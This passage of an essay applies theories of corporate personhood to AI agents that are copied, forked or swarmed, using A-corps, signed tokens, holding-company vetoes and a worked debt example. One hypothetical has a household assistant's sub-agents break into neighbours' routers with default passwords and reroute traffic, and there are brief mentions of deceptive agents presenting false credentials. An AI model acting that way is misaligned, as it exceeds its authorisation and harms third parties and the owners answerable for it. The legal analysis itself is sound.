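# Corporate personhood theories and the accountability of AI agents that are copied, forked and run in parallel

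## Legal persons, AI agents and the problem of copies

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons from birth. Companies, universities, cities and states are also legal persons. Lawyers call this second group artificial persons or, in a broad sense, corporations. They have argued since the nineteenth century about what a corporation is. By 1953 the argument had gone quiet, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reported a common opinion that it was dead.

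The debate over corporate personhood has revived, partly because of software. Firms now use AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or messages. These agents place orders and make promises, and some of their actions cost other people money. Some scholars propose that an agent should itself be liable for such losses, much as a company is. But dividing a company takes a legal procedure that leaves records, whereas anyone who holds an AI agent's files can copy it, split it, run a thousand copies at once or replace its model in minutes, without telling anyone.

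### What the status does

The word "person" is misleading here because the legal status does not imply a mind or a moral claim. *Legal Personhood* (2023), by the legal theorist Visa Kurki, treats the status as a bundle of separate abilities and burdens. Those that matter most for debts are owning property, being a party to a contract, appearing in court, and bearing responsibility for harm. Together, they allow a judgment against a legal person to be paid only from that person's own property.

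A legal person can have some of these abilities and lack others. In many civil-law countries, an infant owns property outright, while a guardian signs the papers and handles the payments. On Kurki's view, an isolated legal right does not make something a person. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on a sidewalk the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, and also gives rights to bicycles, but a driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner.

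Corporations add something that human beings lack: they can outlive everyone in them. Medieval monks could not own property but their monasteries had to, and Pope Innocent IV resolved the difficulty by declaring monasteries fictional persons, which could hold assets though nobody could excommunicate them. A modern company can likewise replace every owner and every member of staff and still own its warehouse and owe its bank. (American readers may know corporate personhood from *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision on election spending. That case concerned constitutional rights, which European business corporations typically lack although they are legal persons too.)

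The number of legal persons need not match the number of human beings involved. In one of Kurki's examples, Mary, a vet, sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., for her practice. She now signs contracts in two capacities, each with its own property and debts. A single company may also have a hundred thousand shareholders. Nothing in the concept of a legal person ties the number of legal persons to the number of running programs either.

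No AI system is a legal person today. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot named Sophia in 2017, which Kurki dismisses as a marketing stunt. When software concludes a trade, statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validate the deal without recognising the software as a party. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the law treats software as an extension of its user, so its errors bind the user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Lawmakers could change this. Legal systems have already given personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, discusses doing the same for some AI systems in *AI and the Law* (2025). The Commission calls the option "perhaps radical" and doubts that any present system is advanced enough to warrant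 it.

### Three accounts of the corporation

Three theories of the corporation recur in the legal literature, under names that vary a little from writer to writer.

Concession theory is the view that a corporation is a person only because the state makes it one. The US Supreme Court gave the classic statement in 1819, describing a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On this view, a corporation has only the rights and duties that the law gives it.

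Aggregate theory is the view that a corporation is shorthand for the people who make it up and the contracts among them. On this view, the corporation's interests are theirs, and its personhood is a convenient way to avoid naming them all.

Real-entity theory is the view that an organisation is an actor distinct from its members, and that the law recognises organisations rather than creating them. On this view, a group that deliberates and acts as a unit exists before anyone registers it. Kurki compares incorporation to a cloak that makes such a group visible to the law.

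### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the stored numbers that training produces. The agent's instructions set its role, limits and current task. Its memory records what has happened so far, including the orders it has placed and the promises it has made. The model acts through tools, which are programs such as a browser or a payment system, and credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to them. Another program, the harness, connects these parts by calling the model, carrying out the action it proposes and feeding back the result.

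These parts need not be kept in one place. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes how engineers at the company, which develops the Claude models, first put everything into one software container and lost the whole session when the container failed. They then separated the parts. The log of events is now outside the harness, so after a crash a new harness can read the log and continue from the last entry. Credentials are in a vault that the code Claude writes cannot reach, because an attacker who tricked the model into revealing them could start new, unrestricted sessions. If any part other than the log fails, an identical replacement can take over, but the log has to be preserved.

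Engineers have begun to define, for their own purposes, which of these parts make up the agent. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define it as an identity file (name, role, relationships, values), the memory, and the "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the harness and the host computer as replaceable equipment. To test this, they took a working agent with a stock of private memories and moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then switched it from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and finally changed its chat service from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks all remained intact. In a further series of five supervised trials, a different system completed a half-finished arithmetic task begun under Codex, and the task returned with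 its records in order.

That is good evidence that the records can survive a change of model, but not that the new model behaves like the old one, which Zhao and Zhao do not claim. They also do not offer their scheme as a theory of personhood. A lawyer could reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere, for instance around the account that the agent spends from.

A debt is a commitment, and an agent's commitments have to be stored somewhere. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes the state that any running program has from memory, which is stored state that shapes an agent's later decisions and commitments. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, separates identity, which covers an agent's attributable properties and commitments, from memory, which holds experience that can be revised. An operator can edit the file that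 stores either one, or leave it out of a copy, so a supplier's claim for payment should hardly depend on which file the operator kept.

### Copying, forking, merging and replacing

Model weights and text files of instructions and memory can be copied exactly, any number of times. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that "copying an agent" can therefore mean duplicating the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation to date. A copy of the weights alone has the original's abilities but not its history, while duplicating everything produces two agents with the same past, each with an equal claim to have made the original's earlier promises.

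Copying an AI agent does not copy its money. If an agent with $100,000 is copied, both copies have access to the same $100,000. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar case with files. *Work with sessions* defines a session as the stored history of an agent's work, including its prompts, tool calls and results. A developer who forks a session creates a second one with its own identifier, which starts with the same history and then diverges, while the original stays as it was. Forking does not copy the computer's files, so Anthropic warns that a forked agent's edits are real and visible to any other session working in the same folder.

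An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and working memory. Running many instances in parallel is routine, and some systems do it unprompted. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on one task. A swarm may mix models from rival companies. Many of its members run for a few minutes and leave no record except any logs someone chose to keep.

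| Operation | Weights | Instructions | Memory | Tools and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact duplicate | Exact duplicate, if included | Duplicate up to the moment of copying, if included | Same keys to the same accounts, unless someone issues new ones |
| Parallel running | Shared by instances of the same model | Often different for each instance | Separate working memory, sometimes a common store | Often shared; the operator can limit each instance |
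| Forking | The same at first | Can change in either branch | Shared past, then separate; a branch may start with none | Someone has to divide them |
| Merging | One set stays in use, or several side by side | Someone has to settle one set | Two histories to reconcile | Can go into one pool |
| Replacing the model | New | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The memory entry for merging understates the difficulty. Two branches may have recorded inconsistent information or made promises that a single party cannot all keep. Zhao and Zhao list the merging of diverged memories among the questions their design leaves open.

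Replacing the model leaves most of the row unchanged but changes the part that makes the decisions. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one at a time until none of the original timber is left. An agent may start on one model, then receive updated weights, then revised instructions, and no single change looks like the end of that agent.

Duplicates also raise the question of who may act. If an operator copies an agent's directory onto two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so it cannot show which of them is entitled to continue. Under Zhao and Zhao's rule, copying memory does not copy authority. In their system, the old copy stops before the new one starts, and a counter advances so that requests bearing the old number fail. This blocks old requests only if the receiving software checks the counter, which Slack and Telegram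 do not do. The scheme does not cover a stray copy that holds its own usable credentials, which must be stopped by whoever can cancel them, such as a bank.

### What it takes to hold an agent to account

A creditor who wants to collect from an agent, or from whoever stands behind it, several months after a deal needs to know whom to pursue. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean the link between an AI's act and its principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acted, and they compare establishing that link to the checks banks make on their customers' identities. They expect resistance, because anyone who uses agents risks liability and so has a reason to keep the link faint. Starting another instance of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity. English company law deals with the corresponding problem by requiring companies to file annual accounts and the names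 of their directors and the people who control them. The Law Commission expects that an AI with legal personality and human owners would need something similar. An AI with no owner would still need an equivalent of a name, a birth date and a government number.

The creditor also needs assets to claim against. A defendant with too little to pay what a court awards is judgment-proof, and an AI system could easily be designed that way. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. The Law Commission's reasons against granting AI systems legal personality include the risk that they could serve as "liability shields" for developers. Human principals can also be judgment-proof, dead or in another country, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues give for wanting agents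 with something of their own to lose.

Finally, the party held accountable must be the same party that acted, even if months have passed. For a company, the public register establishes this. Engineers have proposed registers for agents as well. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes one that can tie events before and after a change of model to a single recorded identity, while leaving open whether the result is "the same mind". *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a ledger of an agent's creation date, completed reviews, promotions and demotions, with a continuity score between 0 and 1 that drops to zero whenever the principal resets the agent. The score is meant to make the agent's future allocation of work and resources depend on its present identity surviving. Both designs rely on what operators report, so a principal could evade a creditor by leaving the copy that kept the money out of the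 register.

For legal purposes, an agent is *persistent* if a later claimant can identify it as the same party after its parts have changed. It is *accountable* if it is persistent and has something a court can take from it.

### Ines's purchasing agent

An invented case combines these difficulties. Ines owns a workshop and runs a purchasing agent with $100,000 in an account. In March the agent orders parts for $80,000, payable in June. In April it runs as 20 instances, one of which misdescribes a machine to a buyer, who relies on the description and loses $50,000. In May Ines forks the agent. Branch A gets $70,000 and a new task but no memory of either deal, while branch B gets the other $30,000 and the memory of both. In June Ines replaces branch B's model, and branch A earns $40,000 from its new task.

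| Month | Event | Money held | Creditors' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Order for parts, payable in June | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| April | One of 20 instances misdescribes a machine | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| May | Fork into branches A and B | A: $70,000; B: $30,000 | $130,000 |
| June | New model in branch B; branch A earns $40,000 | A: $110,000; B: $30,000 | $130,000 |

By the end of April the claims exceed the account balance by $30,000, so the agent cannot pay everyone even before it is forked. By the end of June the two branches together hold $140,000, which would cover both creditors with $10,000 to spare. But the branch that has the memory of the deals holds less than a quarter of what the creditors claim, and the other branch, which holds the rest of the money, has no record of dealing with them. The instance that misdescribed the machine may have stopped running in April. Branch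 B no longer runs on the model that placed the order, although branch A may still do so.

Who owes the $130,000 depends largely on how far the law would separate the account from Ines's other property. Kurki distinguishes three degrees of separation for an AI's rights and debts. With no separation, the money and the debts are Ines's, as they would be under present law. With partial separation, the agent controls its own pool, but Ines can take it back, so she could empty either branch's pool before June. With total separation, she cannot take it back, and the creditors have to establish whether their claims are against A's pool, B's pool or both.

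That last inquiry makes sense only if an agent can owe money, and some theories deny that it can. Under aggregate theory, the debtors are the people behind the agent, beginning with Ines. Under concession theory, an agent cannot be a debtor unless a state has made it a person, even if branch B has a complete record of the two deals.

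## Concession theory: an AI agent is a legal person if the state registers one

On concession theory, Ines's creditors should first check whether a state has registered a legal person other than Ines. If not, she owes the $130,000 herself. If she had registered a company in February, put the $100,000 in its name and set the agent to trade for it, the company would owe the money. By the end of June it would hold $140,000 and could pay both creditors. The 20 instances, the fork and the new model would make no difference, because they would all have worked for one company with one account.

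Much of the theory's appeal for AI agents is that anyone can count the legal persons on a public register without first deciding how many agents were running or whether branch B was still the same agent after Ines changed its model.

### From the royal charter to the filing form

The phrase "artificial being" comes from the 1819 case *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. King George III had chartered the college in 1769 with a board of 12 trustees. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature renamed it a university, enlarged the board to 21 and let the governor and his council fill the new seats. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former secretary, who had joined the new university and taken the records and the seal with him.

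Chief Justice John Marshall counted immortality and "individuality", by which "a perpetual succession of many persons are considered as the same", among the most important properties that a charter gives a corporation. Marshall was thinking of trustees who die and are replaced. A succession of AI instances or models raises the same difficulty, and a charter resolves it in the same way, because the corporation remains the same when its members change.

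The Supreme Court ruled against New Hampshire in Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract, and the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so the legislature could not change the college as it pleased. Justice Joseph Story added that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and states later wrote such reservations into their laws. An American state that registers AI-run companies would want to reserve the same power from the start.

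Most founders today file a form, pay a fee and receive a certificate without ever dealing with a legislature. Susan Watson, a scholar of company law, has adapted concession theory to this process. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (Micheler and Chim, 2025) sets out her position in order to argue against it. On Watson's account, a company's personhood comes from completing the statutory process, not from any group that existed beforehand. Incorporation, once a favour, is now closer to a right for anyone who meets the requirements. Her best evidence is the shelf company, which a formation firm registers in advance and keeps unused until a customer wants it. A shelf company is as much a legal person as Toyota, although it has no staff, business or routines.

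Watson also argues that the core of a company is a fund, a set of rights that the law keeps separate from the people around it, and that a company does not consist of people. The company acquires a reputation and a way of doing business only after registration, through people's decisions about the fund.

Her argument concerns ordinary companies, but it suits copies unusually well. Copying an agent does not copy its money, so if the company is essentially the fund, a thousand copies add a thousand workers and no new persons. Deleting every copy leaves the company in existence, with its money and its debts. (Micheler and Chim agree that companies begin with incorporation, but hold that a real organisation usually stands behind the legal form.)

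### How an A-corp works

Arbel and colleagues have designed a company form along these lines for AI agents, called the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. Like any other company, it could own property, make contracts, and bring and defend lawsuits in its own name.

An A-corp's owners would have to be identifiable humans who disclose their ownership when it is formed. That is stricter than much American practice. Delaware, for example, lets founders form a limited liability company without naming its owners in the public filing. A sale of an A-corp would take effect only once someone had recorded it publicly, as with land.

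The registry then assigns a unique identifier. Arbel and colleagues prefer a string of letters and digits, because trade names are easy to confuse. American states already give companies file numbers, which customers almost never see. An A-corp would present its number in every dealing, with proof that the AI presenting it is authorized to do so.

That proof depends on a pair of cryptographic keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce signatures with it. The registry publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. Browsers already check websites in much this way, in a fraction of a second. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a June 2026 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three scholars propose that the government issue the key when the A-corp is formed.

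The owner hands the private "master" key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's assets, commit it to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue and revoke tokens, which are lesser credentials limited by time, amount or type of act. It can give a token to another instance, a rival developer's model or a second A-corp. The registry could publish these limits too, so that a supplier can see in advance that an agent may commit the A-corp to at most $10,000. A larger order would fail to verify.

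An investigator can trace each signed act to its token, from the token to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owners.

The last element is a rule that when an AI acts under an A-corp's identity, the act is attributed to the A-corp alone, because the AI instance is not a legal person and cannot owe anything. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job, but an A-corp would have no such defence. If an AI acts without a valid credential, the act is not legally the A-corp's.

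### Seventeen instances on a home network

Arbel and colleagues test the design on a story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when a household assistant, built on an imagined Claude 6.1, offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults an imagined GPT-7 and sends out instances of Qwen, a cheap open model, to examine nearby routers. A network-mapping service, MeshBoost, supplies suggestions. Three months later, FBI agents arrive. Some AI had entered default passwords and routed the household's traffic through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen instances have long since stopped, and nobody claims an agent that appears in the logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)".

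In the second version, the assistant holds the master key of Personal Assistant A-corp #47291 and issues tokens to its helpers.

| Token holder | What the token allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Inspecting network settings | Changing them |
| Instance 5 | Investigating optimisation services | Spending money on them without permission |
| Instance 12 | Approving purchases up to $100 | Anything dearer |
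| GPT-7 | Reading the settings in order to advise | Acting for the A-corp |
| Qwen instances | Viewing nearby routers and taking notes | Everything else |

Suppose MeshBoost charges $60. Instance 12 can buy the service, and the bank needs to check only the signature and the limit. If instance 5 tries to pay without permission, the payment fails. The investigators can trace the purchase to instance 12's token, then to the manager, then to A-corp #47291 and the user who owns it, without deciding whether there was one Claude in the house or 18.

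The break-in itself is harder to attribute to the A-corp. The instance that connected to the neighbour's router needed only the default password, not a token, so it would have left no signature. Under the strict rule, an unsigned act is not the A-corp's. Yet it would be odd to let the A-corp off on that ground when the same rule stops it from pleading that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions. Signatures suit contracts because the other side can refuse an unsigned offer, but the victim of an intrusion or a car accident has no such opportunity. A workable statute would probably have to make the A-corp answer for whatever its token holders do on its business, signed or unsigned, and investigators would then again have to prove whose business the intruder was on.

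Arbel and colleagues would narrow this gap with legal mandates. They expect some businesses to insist on credentials voluntarily, but not enough of them. People harmed by an AI they never chose to deal with, such as a pedestrian hit by a car, cannot ask for credentials first. A deceptive agent can present false ones, a money launderer prefers an anonymous counterparty, and many honest firms would rather not look. AIs that take significant actions in public would therefore have to register, and businesses dealing with them would have to check or share the liability. That might have exposed build 3847.20b when it dealt with MeshBoost, but it would not have stopped the build at the router.

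### A holding company with a veto

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, May 2026) proposes a way to reach a similar result under existing company law. An AI system runs an operating company day to day, and that company makes the contracts and holds the assets. A holding company owns and directs the operating company, can veto its decisions or shut it down, and bears ultimate liability. A human with fiduciary duties controls the holding company. The AI never becomes a legal person. Brensing calls the arrangement "proxy agency", since the operating company is the legal party to everything the software does.

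The operating company's articles would bind it to a purpose, forbid weapons work and human-rights violations, and require quarterly public reports and annual outside audits. The company would keep half of its net profits and spend the other half on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. It would also keep cryptographically secured logs of significant decisions. A criminal violation or a serious security breach would suspend the AI's autonomy at once, and the holding company would take over. Brensing prefers Cyprus or Malta because their law allows one company to serve as another's director, and is developing a pilot with a Cypriot limited company.

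The A-corp's tokens let a stranger check before a deal whether a particular copy has authority, while Brensing's logs and audits mostly help afterwards. Brensing's veto also gives a human a standing power to stop the software. A-corp owners would have that power only if the statute or their own arrangements provided it. The promise of ultimate liability is limited, because a holding company can pay only what it owns and the person behind it pays nothing further unless a court disregards the company form. Brensing relies on courts to do that where someone uses the structure to evade legal obligations.

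### Whether software can already run a company

In 1986, before there was software that might run a company, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published a story about a company without people. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells it. Personless Corporation makes widgets, grows and goes public. Eventually it buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them.

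Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to put software in control of an LLC. A person forms the LLC, writes an operating agreement under which software makes the decisions, and then withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, holds that any existing person or company can do this under present law, and that the software need not be intelligent. In a publisher's interview, Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes a colleague who did not know his own salary, which a bulk computer process was due to raise. Possibly no human knew the new figure, but it was still binding.

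The weak point is that the company has no member. LLC statutes generally expect at least one and often provide for winding up a company that has none. A variant avoids the problem by using two companies. Their founder gives both the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Bayern (2019) also asks how an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. American courts generally apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs, so one permissive state may be enough to make the arrangement work throughout the country.

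In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that Bayern showed how to put an algorithm in control of an LLC, but draws the opposite lesson because of the consequences. LoPucki wrote in an April 2018 newspaper column that the consensus among legal scholars is that doing so breaks no law. *Algorithmic Entities* argues that entities without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over entities that humans run, and that a company's name would help an algorithm hide what it is while it trades and accumulates money.

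So the two scholars disagree less about what the law permits than about whether legislators should change it. Arbel and colleagues reject LoPucki's conclusion that algorithms should not run businesses, and argue that a company form can make agents easier to find. Registration hides the software in LoPucki's account and exposes it in theirs because the state demands different information in each. LoPucki's worst case is an anonymous LLC, while an A-corp has a named owner and must identify itself in every deal. A concession theorist can accept both arguments, since the theory leaves the terms to the state.

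The terms vary a good deal. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so software cannot sit on the board, but this rule does not cover LLCs. Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules in blockchain code. Brensing writes that no jurisdiction has legislated specifically on forming algorithmic entities, which is true only if those statutes are left out. Brensing also counts American and European rules on disclosing a company's real owners as a partial answer to LoPucki, but Arbel and colleagues note that the US Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

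Argentina went furthest when President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp's designers, writing in CLS Blue Sky Blog, supported the bill's aim but criticized its drafting. The bill required an automated company to declare itself in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, and it made the company liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. But it did not provide for keys, a suitable registry or disclosure of real owners, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

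The governing party revived the bill in a Senate committee in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). About a week later the government gave way on its central feature, and companies that run on AI will have to include a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes the change as a response to several weeks of objections, with the bill still before the Senate. Argentina had come close to registering companies with no human in them, and the government's reversal illustrates that, under concession theory, the state decides what becomes a legal person.

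### A name with no coherent agent behind it

The shelf company helps Watson's case, but it also shows that an entry in a register proves little. Suppose Ines registers one company, and both branches of her agent hold its master key. Branch A cancels orders that branch B has just placed, and a supplier receives contradictory letters from the same legal person. The register lists one name, but two programs act under it, and they share neither a memory nor a plan.

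A creditor can mostly accept that. The supplier needs a defendant and a fund, and can sue on the signed order even if the branches disagree with each other. Human companies contradict themselves too, and a court does not excuse a late delivery because the sales department never spoke to the warehouse. I think the reply succeeds on compensation, provided the fund has money in it.

A fine can prevent harm by changing a company's conduct, but only if something inside the company responds to losing money. Arbel and colleagues expect the need for assets to make A-corps coherent over time, but registration alone does not guarantee this. Reyes argues that the legal treatment of an artificial system should depend on how the system works in its actual setting. On that view, a state should require more than a name and a fee to register an AI agent.

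### Stolen and shared keys

Under the A-corp rule, whoever holds the master key has authority, even a thief. A stranger who obtains the key can sign away everything the A-corp has, and the law would treat each signature as genuine, whereas under ordinary company law a stranger who forges a director's signature does not usually bind the company. Arbel and colleagues say that a manager that gives broad permissions to the wrong AI has no legal recourse, since the law has no way of recognising the manager apart from the key.

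Copying makes shared credentials more likely than in a human firm. An operator who duplicates the manager along with its credentials ends up with two fully authorised managers whose signatures are indistinguishable. An A-corp could also deliberately rent its tokens to outsiders who do not want their own names on the register. An investigator would then trace the outsiders' acts to an owner who knew nothing about them and may have very little money.

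Part of the reply is that tokens limit the damage. When an employee loses a laptop, the company can cancel that employee's access without affecting anyone else's, and Arbel and colleagues point out that firms already manage their chat software this way. The strict rule also puts the loss on the party best able to guard the key, since a supplier cannot inspect an A-corp's internal security. Neither point helps much when the thief has the master key. Someone outside the software must then be able to have that key cancelled and replaced, and the obvious candidate is the human owner, acting through the registry. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the credentials as revocable, but a revocation takes effect only when it reaches the registry, and an agent can place many orders before anyone notices the theft.

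### Companies by the thousand

Anyone who completes the process can incorporate, so the number of legal persons depends on how many forms people or their software file. Suppose Ines had registered each of her 20 instances as a separate A-corp and divided the $100,000 equally among them. The register would be accurate, and the buyer who lost $50,000 to a false description could identify the A-corp responsible. But that A-corp would have only $5,000, so the buyer would recover a tenth of the loss.

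Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would split their businesses among large numbers of A-corps. Each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and a divided business is awkward to run. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. Trading partners could also refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little money. Where those pressures fail, courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they have underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own or used it to cover a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this more readily for A-corps.

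The comparison with AT&T offers little comfort, because subsidiaries are a nuisance for human firms only insofar as people have to keep the accounts and file the returns, and agents do that work cheaply. Trading partners can protect themselves, but the pedestrian cannot. Piercing the veil takes a lawsuit, and few people will bring one over a small loss. The remaining safeguard is the state's control over registration. A registry could demand minimum capital or insurance for each A-corp, in proportion to the harm it might do, and this would discourage splitting more reliably than a filing fee. Concession theory has an advantage here, because a state that creates the person can refuse to create one that lacks the required capital or insurance.

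A state can refuse registration only for itself, however. LoPucki worried that algorithmic companies would move to the jurisdiction with the fewest requirements, and the rule that Bayern relies on, under which other states defer to the place of formation, makes such a move easier. Arbel and colleagues would make access to American markets and computing power conditional on proper registration. That should work against an agent that has to rent computers from a large American provider, but it would do much less against one that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machines, under the name of a company from a state that registers companies without checks.

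## Aggregate theory: look through the agent to the people behind it

If no state has registered a company, concession theory leaves Ines as the debtor by default. Aggregate theory also makes her the debtor, but because it treats a company's name as shorthand for people. A creditor should therefore ask which people gave the agent its task, its money and its model. Ines set the agent to work and it traded with her money, so she owes the $130,000, and her creditors can collect it from the agent's accounts or anything else she owns.

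### The firm as a web of contracts

The modern version of the theory comes from economics. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. People don't treat the wheat market as an individual with wishes of its own, because its price plainly results from the dealings of many people, and Jensen and Meckling thought it was a mistake to treat a firm that way.

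Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law scholar at UCLA, argues that people act and corporations do not. When a company bribes an official, someone paid the bribe and someone may have approved it. A fine on the company falls on shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the bribe, while the person who paid it may have moved to another job. Bainbridge also amended the economists' model by arguing that the corporation has a nexus, its board of directors, which makes the contracts and has the final say. Someone applying the theory to software should therefore look first for whoever had the power to delegate a decision to it.

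The theory is hard to reconcile with limited liability, because if a company is only its people, they might be expected to pay its debts. The theory's defenders reply that creditors agree to the limit. A bank that lends to a small company knows that it cannot take the owner's house, so it charges more or asks for a personal guarantee. If Ines had traded through a company, her supplier could have done the same. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has agreed to no such limit. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, what their company owes to the victims of its wrongs. If lawmakers applied that rule to A-corps, splitting a business into hundreds of them would no longer protect its owner from the pedestrian's claim.

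### People around the agent, instances inside it

The theory can apply to an AI agent in two ways, because an agent has people around it and instances inside it. The people around Ines's agent include the developer that trained the model, the firm that built a purchasing product on it, and Ines, who pays for the product and gives it instructions. Contracts connect them all, and a court can look through the agent to any of them.

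The alternative is to treat the agent as a company with, say, 20 running copies as its shareholders. But human shareholders can owe money because each is already a legal person with property that a court can reach. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article in which Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that present AI systems are not legal persons and cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility in their own right. If so, 20 instances could not owe money together either, and they could not form a web of contracts with one another because none of them can assent.

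So a swarm is not a kind of partnership, however well its members cooperate. This also undercuts the argument that a swarm could be a person because a company, which also has many parts, is one. On aggregate theory, a company can owe money only because its parts can.

Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation is a harder case for aggregate theory because it has no shareholders or staff for its name to refer to. An aggregate theorist would have to assign its debts to the people who set it up, or concede that the law had created a debtor with no members.

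### The case against making the agent a person

Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. His main reason is that a corporation is an aggregation of human beings, so an investigator can ultimately trace its decisions to managers and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour may be opaque even to its makers. If the law made an AI system a person, the engineers who made it autonomous could deny that they controlled what it did. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls this "responsibility laundering". Chesterman would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security to cover harm. He accepts that companies could hold AI systems if the limits on their liability were transparent and courts could pierce the corporate veil as they do now.

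Some legal systems treat temples and rivers as persons, which seems to count against his view because neither is a group of people. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center, answers this in a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She argues that nonhuman legal persons have operated through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the business corporation, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Each has someone whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". New Zealand's Whanganui River acts through two appointed guardians. An AI agent reverses the arrangement, because it can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. Rajagopalan argues that personhood alone would supply a name for the court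 papers but no representative, assets or way to stop the activity.

Her history supports less than it may seem to. *Law at the Speed of AI* states a similar rule, that legal responsibility for nonhuman persons ultimately remains with identifiable humans, but a company's director does not normally pay the company's debts. An officeholder gives a court someone to question and command, but the money has to come from somewhere else, so Rajagopalan separately requires financial backing.

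*The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 Stanford white paper by Gervais and Nay, gives the most detailed account of how to do without personhood. It separates three matters that writers on AI often run together: status (who is a person), attribution (whose act something was) and governance (insurance, regulation and the like). The law can settle attribution without settling status. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed away his farm and later said he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe he was serious. If intent in contract law doesn't depend on anyone's actual state of mind, a court can treat an agent's purchase as intended without deciding whether software has intentions. The owner's decision to deploy the agent for buying supplies the intention the court needs.

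Gervais and Nay also tested whether agents behave purposefully enough for this to make sense. In 50 trials in which one thing after another went wrong, no agent drifted from its objective, even when it gave up. Agents switched programming languages and wrote their own cryptographic code, though nothing in their prompts suggested either. So no human chose those steps, but a human chose the goal and released the agent to pursue it. Treating such conduct as purposeful stops each person in the chain from blaming the machine's autonomy. Each would then be responsible for what they controlled: the developer for the design, the deployer for the safeguards, the integrator for decisions about workflow, and the user for relying on the output.

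They add that an AI system can turn into "different" persons, and copying makes this a serious objection. A court that attributes acts to Ines needs proof that the March order came from an agent working for her, but it does not have to decide whether branch B is the party that made the order.

### Laws that already look through the software

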